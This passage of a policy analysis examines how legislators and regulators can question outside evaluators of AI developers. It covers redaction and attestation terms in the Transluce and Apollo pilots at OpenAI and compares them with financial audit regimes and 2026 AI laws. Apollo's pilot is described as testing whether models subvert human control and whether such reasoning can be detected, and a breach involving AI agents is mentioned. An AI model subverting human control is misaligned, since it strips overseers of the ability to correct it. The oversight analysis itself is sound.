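Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually detailed terms for a six-week pilot. OpenAI does not pay Transluce, but it covers computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Transluce can send only staff whom OpenAI approves. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. A committee could use the list of refusals to question OpenAI.

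Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report before release and can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. If it disagrees with a redaction, it can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

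The ban on publishing results about internal-only models may matter more than the redactions. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. Most of the agents in the Hugging Face breach ran on an unreleased model, and these terms would prevent Transluce from publishing a similar problem it found in a model like that. The Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings. Transluce describes that committee as independent, but it belongs to the board of OpenAI's parent foundation. A legislature should not treat the committee's review as a substitute for its own scrutiny, though it can ask the committee for the unredacted report.

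### Apollo's terms, clause by clause

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will test four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not behaved this way during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour.

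The access clause limits Apollo to these claims and to particular models and periods. Within those limits, Apollo should get relevant code, training data and results, and be able to question intermediate versions of the models, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or exposes intellectual property, but not merely because the information is unfavourable.

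The redaction clause has a similar limit. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding looks bad. However, most embarrassing facts about a company's internal systems are also confidential, so OpenAI will often have a permitted reason to ask, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it was the real one. If OpenAI removes the evidence and leaves the conclusion, readers have to trust Apollo, much as the jury in *Melendez-Diaz* had to trust a laboratory certificate that omitted which tests were run.

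Apollo is allowed to explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. This is one of what Apollo calls its "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. These terms are much better than those METR and Redwood accepted for their summer pilot. If Apollo reports that a redaction removed its main evidence for the third claim, a committee would know which claim to pursue but not what the evidence was, and Apollo might not be free to disclose it.

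Under the attestation clause, Apollo can publish information from a conversation with an employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In the invented example, the evaluator could publish the engineer's remark about the weekend in March if the company attested to it, or report the failure if the evaluator found it in the logs. If the company declined to attest and the logs were unavailable, the evaluator could report the refusal and how it limited the conclusions, but could not repeat the remark.

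This clause can make a report more accurate, because engineers sometimes misremember and a company's formal statement is better evidence than an informal conversation. It also gives a committee a statement to hold the company to. But the company decides whether to confirm a fact that may embarrass it. When an evaluator reports a refusal, the committee should ask the company what it declined to attest to and why. If the committee can get an answer from the evaluator, it can then check whether the company's account matches the original conversation.

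Apollo may discuss confidential matters only with employees whom OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest candidates. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. That makes the attestation clause more restrictive, since messages between colleagues would be an obvious independent check on what an engineer had said.

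By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing publicly about the scope of the evaluation. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the evaluation as covering only part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. He said the evaluators had access to the company's largest training run, transcripts, monitors and staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither side had publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused.

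A legislature could clear up much of this by writing to both organisations, asking each for a dated list of Apollo's requests and OpenAI's replies, and then questioning them about any differences between the lists. Nightingale predicts that Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion, but this remains only a prediction until somebody produces such a list. If it proves right, legislators should find out whether the cause was the difficulty of the problem or missing access before they treat the result as neutral.

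Chen also said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions while talks were still going on. An evaluator that has the right to describe its limits in public may still jeopardize further access by doing so, because that access depends on the company's goodwill.

### Whether the agreements allow testimony

Publication terms do not determine what an evaluator may say when a legislator asks a direct question. Transluce's statement covers access, staff, pay, disputes and publication, but does not mention testimony to legislators or regulators. Apollo's clauses on redaction, explanation and attestation cover what it may publish. OpenAI's descriptions of METR's and Goodfire's assignments cover access and the work itself. None of these provisions expressly allows an evaluator to give an oversight body material that the evaluator could not publish.

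A careful evaluator will therefore assume that confidentiality still applies at a voluntary hearing. A congressional subpoena can override the contract, but a committee must know in advance that it needs one. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, answered senators' questions in September, before Apollo announced its agreement with OpenAI. If the senators invited him back to discuss the pilot, his lawyers might well want a subpoena first.

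Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* commits the organisation to engaging closely with relevant government bodies. This general commitment is a useful sign of willingness, but it does not release Apollo from a specific promise to a client or partner.

OpenAI gives its own employees a clearer assurance. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* states that they have the right to make disclosures to government agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the California Attorney General's Office. Disclosure to the attorney general has some practical importance, because that office sued OpenAI in November, partly over the Hugging Face breach. But the policy is for employees, so in the example the engineer could cite it when reporting the monitoring failure to the attorney general, while the evaluator who heard about the failure over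 lunch would have to look for protection elsewhere.

Future agreements could fix this by stating that nothing in them prevents the evaluator from answering a legislature or regulator. The developer could reasonably ask for notice and for the chance to request a private session. Without such a clause, an evaluator invited to a hearing may have only days to work out with its lawyers what it is allowed to say.

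### Why developers want these limits, and what critics reply

Reuters reported in October that AI companies worry evaluators working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals. The worry is reasonable, since METR has received confidential information from four competing developers. A company might also lose an advantage if an evaluator published how the company trained a model. But there are ways to reduce this risk without withholding findings. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for cool-off periods, which presumably restrict what an evaluator's staff can do for competitors afterwards.

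Security is a stronger reason to withhold findings, because an exact description of a hole in a company's safeguards could help an attacker. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that in September OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix findings before publication. Once the company has fixed the hole, this reason is much weaker unless other companies have the same hole. It usually justifies delaying publication, but not withholding a finding permanently.

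A company can also argue that its staff will speak more freely if evaluators can't publish their remarks. Britain's National Audit Office made a similar prediction when it refused to release its drafts. Von Arx agrees that candid employees are valuable, because they "tell you what you're missing", but draws the opposite conclusion about access. OpenAI chooses the employees and requires a record of formal conversations, according to Infobae. An employee with bad news may therefore hesitate to share it, even though Apollo can't publish the remark.

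Recent dismissals may add to that hesitation. According to thezvi, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with the METR report on Hugging Face, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. All three said the November terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. One, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why evaluators were still negotiating for small improvements when Altman had already promised them access like an employee's. The researchers have a grievance against the company, but they also know better than most outsiders what an evaluator might miss.

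Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what it covers. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) OpenAI replied to critics that this kind of assessment has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and have a process for getting official statements about things they learn informally. The newsletter thezvi welcomes the work because OpenAI arranged it voluntarily, but says it falls well short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

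The developers' reasons justify keeping some details out of a public report. They are much weaker reasons for withholding those details from a committee that can protect them, and weaker still for stopping an evaluator from saying that a redaction exists. A note that the company removed two paragraphs about monitoring would be of very little use to a rival or a hacker. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists greater transparency about risks among the benefits of outside assessments, and readers can't get much of that benefit if they don't know whether a report is complete.

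### Closed sessions, reading rooms and the full text

In a closed session, a committee can question the evaluator about redacted passages and staff conversations. This suits the monitoring failure well, because members could learn when it happened and who knew, then decide whether to call the company's managers. But the evaluator may still need a subpoena before answering, and members normally can't use what they hear publicly until the committee votes to release it. As in a private staff interview, outsiders can't correct a wrong answer.

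A reading room lets legislators see a document without taking a copy away. In April 2019, the US Justice Department offered twelve senior legislators, each with one aide, a less redacted version of Mueller's report in a secure room. The grand jury material stayed redacted. Democratic leaders refused, partly because they could not have discussed the text with other members of their committees. In 2016, members of the German parliament could go to the economy ministry to read draft texts of a planned trade agreement between the European Union and the United States, but they could not copy them or discuss the contents publicly.

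Conditions like these are especially awkward for a technical report. A legislator could read METR and Redwood's 61-page report in an afternoon, but might need a specialist to explain why a particular page matters. The arrangement works better if the committee's technical staff can read the report, take notes that stay in the room, and come back after talking to the authors. It would not work for the roughly one thousand transcripts behind the August report, which the investigators could not read without AI.

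If the company or evaluator gives the committee the full text, staff can compare it with the public version line by line and prepare much better questions. The US Freedom of Information Act does not apply to Congress, so a journalist could not use it to get the report from the committee. But the company still has to trust the members to keep any promise of confidentiality. In 1971, Senator Mike Gravel read aloud from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee meeting and placed the rest in its record. The Supreme Court later held that the Constitution protected him from having to answer for this in court.

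A committee could first ask for a list of redactions with the length, subject and reason for each, which would be less sensitive than the full text. Lawyers in American civil cases routinely exchange such lists when they withhold privileged documents. The committee could then request the full text of only the passages relevant to its work, and ask the evaluator in a closed session whether the stated reasons were fair. This would be a practical way to check whether OpenAI is keeping its promise to Apollo not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

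Even the full text contains only what the evaluator looked for and wrote down. If the agreement began in April, the text will not mention the failure in March, and the committee will have to ask the company for its monitoring records.

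## How regulators question the authors of third-party reports

OpenAI's published terms don't make clear what evaluators may tell an oversight body. Financial regulators settle this before a reviewer starts work. British regulators control what goes into the reviewer's contract, and US inspectors can go through an auditor's files and question the staff. A regulator with powers like these can ask most of a committee's technical questions in private, often while the work is under way.

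### Skilled person reviews in Britain

Section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) order an outside review of a bank, insurer or other financial firm. The reviewer, called a skilled person, is often an accountancy or consulting firm. The FCA's *Policy on the use of skilled persons* (2024) lists four uses for these reviews: measuring a risk, tracking it, stopping it from growing, and responding once something has gone wrong. A review usually goes like this:

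1. The FCA notifies the firm in writing of the review. The FCA's *SUP 5.4 Appointment and reporting process* allows it to specify the form of the report.
2. Either the FCA appoints the skilled person or the firm appoints someone whom the FCA has nominated or approved. The firm bears the cost either way.
3. If the firm does the hiring, its contract must "require and permit" the skilled person to cooperate with the FCA and pass on certain information, both during and after the appointment, under the FCA's *SUP 5.5 Duties of firms* (2016). The firm must also waive any duty of confidentiality that would get in the way.
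4. The skilled person does the work with the firm's help. The FCA can ask for drafts and working papers.
5. The firm normally gets a chance to comment on a draft before the report goes to the FCA.

The words "require and permit" cover reviewers who want to tell the regulator something but need permission because they fear the client will sue, and also reviewers who must be obliged to speak because they would rather keep the client happy.

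Under Apollo's attestation clause, OpenAI can often keep an engineer's lunchtime remark out of a report. By contrast, a skilled person who hears from a bank's engineer over lunch that its fraud-detection software failed can tell the FCA the same day if the failure looks like a serious breach of the rules. The FCA can then ask the bank for the engineer's account.

The arrangement does not depend on anything specific to banking. The FCA's *Duties of critical third parties* (2025) imposes the same contract rule on suppliers, such as cloud computing companies, whose failure could disrupt the financial system. A legislature could add a similar clause to an AI evaluator's contract with very little drafting.

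Because the firm pays for the review, a skilled person who hopes for more work from the firm may soften a criticism. The FCA can reject the firm's choice of skilled person, which makes this riskier, but a skilled person could also write what the FCA seems to want to hear.

### How the American accounting board inspects audits

An auditor's opinion on a US public company's accounts is short and mostly in standard wording. The auditor states that the accounts are fairly presented and that the audit provided a reasonable basis for that opinion. Shareholders cannot check whether the audit provided that basis. After accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 to check this on shareholders' behalf.

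The Act requires audit firms to keep their working papers for at least seven years, in enough detail to support their conclusions. The board inspects firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and smaller ones every three years, as Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* explains. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the working papers and talk to the people who did the work. The firm can respond to a draft of the inspection report, much as a British department does during clearance.

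If the board suspects a violation, it can open an investigation and demand documents and testimony from the firm and its staff. A firm that refuses can lose its registration, and with it the right to audit public companies. The board has less power over the audited company. It can ask the company's managers to testify, but if they decline, it has to ask the Securities and Exchange Commission to subpoena them. The board can therefore more easily find out why an auditor accepted a figure than why the company produced it.

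### What the signed opinions had left out

The most serious inspection findings appear in Part I.A of the board's reports. They mean the inspectors believed the auditor had signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it, though the accounts may still have been right. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports such findings in 26 per cent of inspected audits by the four largest firms in both 2022 and 2023. Across firms of all sizes, the rate was 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters.

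Results for the largest firms then improved sharply. Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, reports these figures for 2025:

| Firm | Inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Deloitte | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 5% |
| PricewaterhouseCoopers | 9% |
| KPMG | 13% |
| Grant Thornton | 33% |
| BDO | 34% |

Inspectors found these deficiencies in six of 64 audits at PricewaterhouseCoopers, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. A shareholder reading all 64 opinions would have had little chance of picking out the six. Auditors of brokerage firms did far worse, with the board's staff finding faults in 66 per cent of the audits they inspected in 2025, down from more than 75 per cent the year before (Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults,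 Watchdog Says* (2026)).

These rates do not apply to audits in general, because inspectors choose many of the audits they review based on risk. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) adds that inspection findings are not meant to assess a firm comprehensively. The centre represents audit firms, but the point is fair. Still, hundreds of auditors had signed statements that their evidence was adequate, and inspectors who read the files disagreed with a large share of them. An ordinary hearing would probably have missed this, because an auditor asked "Did you have enough evidence?" would have said yes, repeating what the signed opinion stated.

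The public does not see all of the board's findings. Under the Act, the board keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls confidential if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months. In March 2026, the board published withheld parts of an earlier report because the firm had not done so (PCAOB, 2026). The rule gives firms a good reason to fix problems, but investors never learn about the ones fixed in time.

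### Yearly audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the European Union to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, such as assessing and reducing the risks its service creates. The company must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises and answer the auditor's oral and written questions.

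The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Unless the opinion is simply positive, the report must include recommendations and a timetable. The company then has one month to adopt an audit implementation report explaining how it will carry out each recommendation. If it rejects a recommendation, it must give its reasons and any alternative measures.

The European Commission and a national regulator receive the audit report and the company's response. The company must publish both within three months of receiving the audit report. The published versions may omit confidential material or details that would weaken security, but the regulators still get the complete text and the company's reasons for each removal.

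The Commission can also question the auditor. During an investigation of a platform, it can send requests for information to both the platform and the auditing organisation, and it can fine the auditor up to 1 per cent of its annual turnover for a misleading answer. It can interview anyone who agrees. If someone does not agree, it can inspect the premises of the platform or the auditor and ask staff there to explain facts and documents. Inspectors can also require explanations of how a platform's algorithms work.

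A legislator who reads only the published version can at least tell that a specialist has the full one and could ask the author about it. But the Commission mostly has these powers in an investigation, and a routine audit that looks reassuring may never lead to one.

### What AI laws require as of December 2026

The AI laws are newer and mostly give regulators less power. For each law, the table shows who receives the outside report, whether the regulator can question its author, whether anyone must keep the working papers, and whether the company can cut the text. For the state laws, it draws on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) and on the texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026).

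| Law or agreement | Who receives the report | Can the regulator question the author? | Working papers | Can the company cut the text? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The Commission gets the developer's documents or its own experts' findings | Yes, if it appointed the experts; no express power over the developer's evaluators | No rule for evaluators in these articles | They give no right to cut what the Commission requests | Yes; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
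| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, which passes on a redacted copy to the state | No express power in the audit section | The developer keeps the full report; no rule in that section for the auditor's papers | Yes, including the state's copy | **Not yet.** Audits start in 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | The audited company | The state can seek information after a complaint about the auditor | The auditor keeps supporting documents for 10 years | No duty to publish or send it to the state | **Not yet.** Registration starts in 2029 |
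| California SB 813 | The state agency and Legislature get a yearly report on the verifier's methods | No express power | Poor record-keeping can cost a verifier its status | The verifier can redact its own report | **Not yet.** Takes effect on 1 January 2027; criteria due by 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | – | – | – | **Not yet.** Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | A committee of the company's board | No regulator has a role in the audit | No legal duty | No legal limit | Signed on 29 September 2026, but voluntary |

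California's frontier AI law has been in force since January 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither it nor New York's law requires independent audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that advocates had wanted audits in both. No American law in the table had an audit requirement for AI developers in effect in December 2026.

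### Europe's power to repeat the test

The EU AI Act gives the Commission a way to check the claims of general-purpose model developers, though it does not require them to commission a yearly audit. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documents a developer must keep, including its evaluation results, and any further information it needs to judge whether the developer is complying.

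If that is not enough, or if the Commission is investigating a risk that could affect the whole market, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model. The Commission can appoint independent experts for this and require access to the model, including its source code. It must set out the arrangements in implementing rules, including how it selects the experts. The Commission can fine a developer that withholds documents or access up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

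An expert whom the Commission appoints works for the Commission and can expect to answer its questions. But both articles are directed at the developer, not at an evaluator the developer hired. The Commission can ask the developer how the evaluator ran a test, but the developer may not know the evaluator's reasoning.

A voluntary code of practice under the Act partly helps. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to give the AI Office available reports by outside evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality duties allow. A restrictive contract between the evaluator and the developer could still prevent the AI Office from getting a report.

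Article 92 may matter more than an interview, because it lets the Commission repeat a test on the model itself. But the Commission can't repeat an incident, and if a company has deactivated the model, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face breach, the Commission would have to rely on logs and people's memories of what happened.

### Illinois gives the state a redacted copy

Illinois became the first US state to require outside audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train the largest models. Each must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has followed its own published safety framework and the Act's other transparency rules.

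The auditor must get access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The report must describe the methods used, the information reviewed and any material departures from the rules. It must also list the people who worked on the audit, and the lead auditor must sign it, so a regulator would know whom to question.

Illinois has not given the regulator an express right to question the auditor, and it lets the developer redact the report before the regulator receives it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, then send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The developer can remove what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as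 those concerns allow.

Suppose a developer cites cybersecurity as the reason for removing a paragraph about a monitoring failure. Under the Digital Services Act's approach, the regulator would still read the paragraph. In Illinois, the Attorney General would receive the same redacted version as the public, perhaps with a note that the missing text concerned security. DLA Piper found no provision that gives any state body an explicit right to the full version.

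The Illinois legislature seems to have expected officials to obtain full reports sometimes. The Act exempts unredacted audit reports and the auditor's working papers and notes from the state's freedom of information law if the agency or the Attorney General has them. The Attorney General might obtain them by agreement or while enforcing the Act, which carries penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Giving the state the full report from the start would be simpler, since the exemption already protects it from disclosure to journalists and competitors.

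A lack of working papers can also make questioning difficult. The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years, but it can restrict the auditor's note-taking and stop the auditor from copying or removing material. An inspector trying to find out in 2029 why the auditor accepted a claim might have the report but hardly any notes. An accounting inspector would treat missing evidence in the file as a serious problem in itself.

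Developers could protect their secrets and still let the state read the auditor's notes by keeping the notes in a secure room on their own premises for seven years.

### California regulates the auditors

California's two September 2026 laws focus on the people who do the audits. From 1 January 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone to register with the state before selling or conducting an audit of the controls needed to comply with state AI law. An auditor may not check its own work or use staff who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months.

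The auditor's report must describe its limitations, including material gaps in evidence or access. METR and Redwood disclosed such gaps voluntarily in their 2026 work, but registered auditors will be required to do so. They must also keep the documents that support their results for at least 10 years, three years longer than Sarbanes-Oxley requires of financial auditors.

The report goes to the audited company. After someone alleges that an auditor has broken the rules, the state can investigate and obtain the information it reasonably needs. This is narrower than the accounting board's power to choose an audit and open the file without a complaint. The auditor's own staff are best placed to complain, and the law protects them if they do. Accountants already licensed in California can instead meet many of these requirements by following their profession's standards, and the state's accountancy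 board would investigate them.

AB 1405 may also leave out much of what AI evaluators now do. For example, a test of whether a model can break into a computer network does not clearly count as an audit of controls that state law requires.

SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme in which the state recognises some auditors as "independent verification organizations". It takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, but the state has until January 2028 to write the criteria. A recognised organisation will report every year to the state agency and the Legislature on its standards, its methods and any changes to its funding or governance, but it does not have to report what it found at a particular developer. Its first report can come no sooner than 12 months after recognition, so if the state recognised the first organisation in January 2028, the Legislature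 might not receive a report until 2029.

An earlier version of the bill would have given legislators more information, because it required a yearly report on whether existing evaluations and safeguards were adequate for the risks the organisations had observed. The final law gives legislators useful material for questioning a verifier about its methods, but they would have to learn about the developers some other way.

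### The White House accord keeps the report inside the company

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors that receives reports from the team and the auditor or evaluator.

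This resembles the way a company's audit committee oversees its financial auditor, but without an accounting board supervising it. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Directors who receive a bad report can order changes, but the accord does not require them to send the report to a regulator or let anyone question the person who wrote it.

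The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories as accepting that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Congress could bring the accord closer to the financial model by making the auditor keep its papers and answer to a federal agency. A bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would partly do this. According to DLA Piper, it would require the federal government to license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers.

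Illinois will let a developer satisfy its rules by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated, provided the federal document requires audits at least as strict as the state's. Signing the accord is unlikely to be enough, because the accord has no requirements.

### Whether private questioning makes public hearings unnecessary

If a regulator has the full report, the working papers and the power to question the auditor, the case for a public hearing on technical facts is weak. An inspector can spend days on a file rather than five minutes with a witness, compare one auditor's work with another's, and come back next year to see what has changed. Secrets are easier to protect in an inspection, so the auditor has less reason to refuse an answer. A competent inspector would almost always do better than a committee on the questions in the invented example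 of 20 test runs, such as who excluded a run and when.

This argument assumes that the regulator is competent and wants to find problems. Legislators might want to check that assumption, given the accounting board's own results. The Big Four's deficiency rate rose from 12 per cent in 2020 to 26 per cent in 2022, then fell to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025. If inspectors looked at about 64 audits at each firm in both 2024 and 2025, as they did at PricewaterhouseCoopers in 2025, the number with serious deficiencies fell from roughly 51 to 20 across the four firms, a drop that is very unlikely to be due to luck alone.

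The auditors may have improved, but the organisation inspecting them had also changed. Accounting Today describes the board and its inspection programme as mostly reconstituted, and Ellis (2026) reports that the board had lost its leadership and part of its budget under deregulatory pressure from the Trump administration. CLS Blue Sky Blog raises the possibility that the results are too good to be true. Because the working papers are confidential, outsiders can't tell from the percentages alone whether the audits got better or the inspections became more lenient.

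Inspection results have misled people before. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect and used them to review the files again beforehand. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. Anyone who relied on its inspection results in the meantime would have been relying on inspections of audits that staff knew in advance would be checked.

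The FCA commissioned a skilled person's report under section 166 on how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated small businesses in financial difficulty, and at first published only summaries. To check how the FCA had handled the report, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee obtained the full version and published it in February 2018. The FCA could question the reviewers throughout, but this did not help former customers who wanted to know whether the summaries were fair.

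These cases support hearings with the regulator more than hearings with the auditor. Members could ask the accounting board's chairman whether inspectors chose the same kinds of audit in 2025 as in 2024, how many hours they spent on each, and how many draft findings their managers dropped. An audit office such as GAO could first examine a sample of the files and report to the committee, so that members could compare his answers with the report. The committee would not need to go through a technical audit line by line.

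Questioning the reviewers requires the regulator's procedures to be public. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary system under which the federal government reviews frontier models. In September, a coalition wrote to him that the framework for these reviews was confidential and should be published (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A committee that doesn't know what the reviewers are supposed to test has little basis for asking whether they tested it properly. Some parts of a test may have to stay secret so that developers can't train for it, but that is a poor reason to withhold the rules on who gets access and what happens after a bad result.

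From January 2029, Illinois's emergency management agency must send state legislators a yearly report with anonymised, combined information about serious AI incidents, which will give them a limited view of the regulator's work. The agency and the Attorney General may also send them individual incident reports, after considering the risks to secrets and security. Legislators could use these reports to ask, for example, why incidents had doubled while every audit found that the developers had complied.

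Most American AI developers, though, do not yet have a regulator that could do the private questioning. Until Illinois's audits begin in 2028, a committee that does not examine the technical facts itself will often be leaving them to a developer's board of directors.
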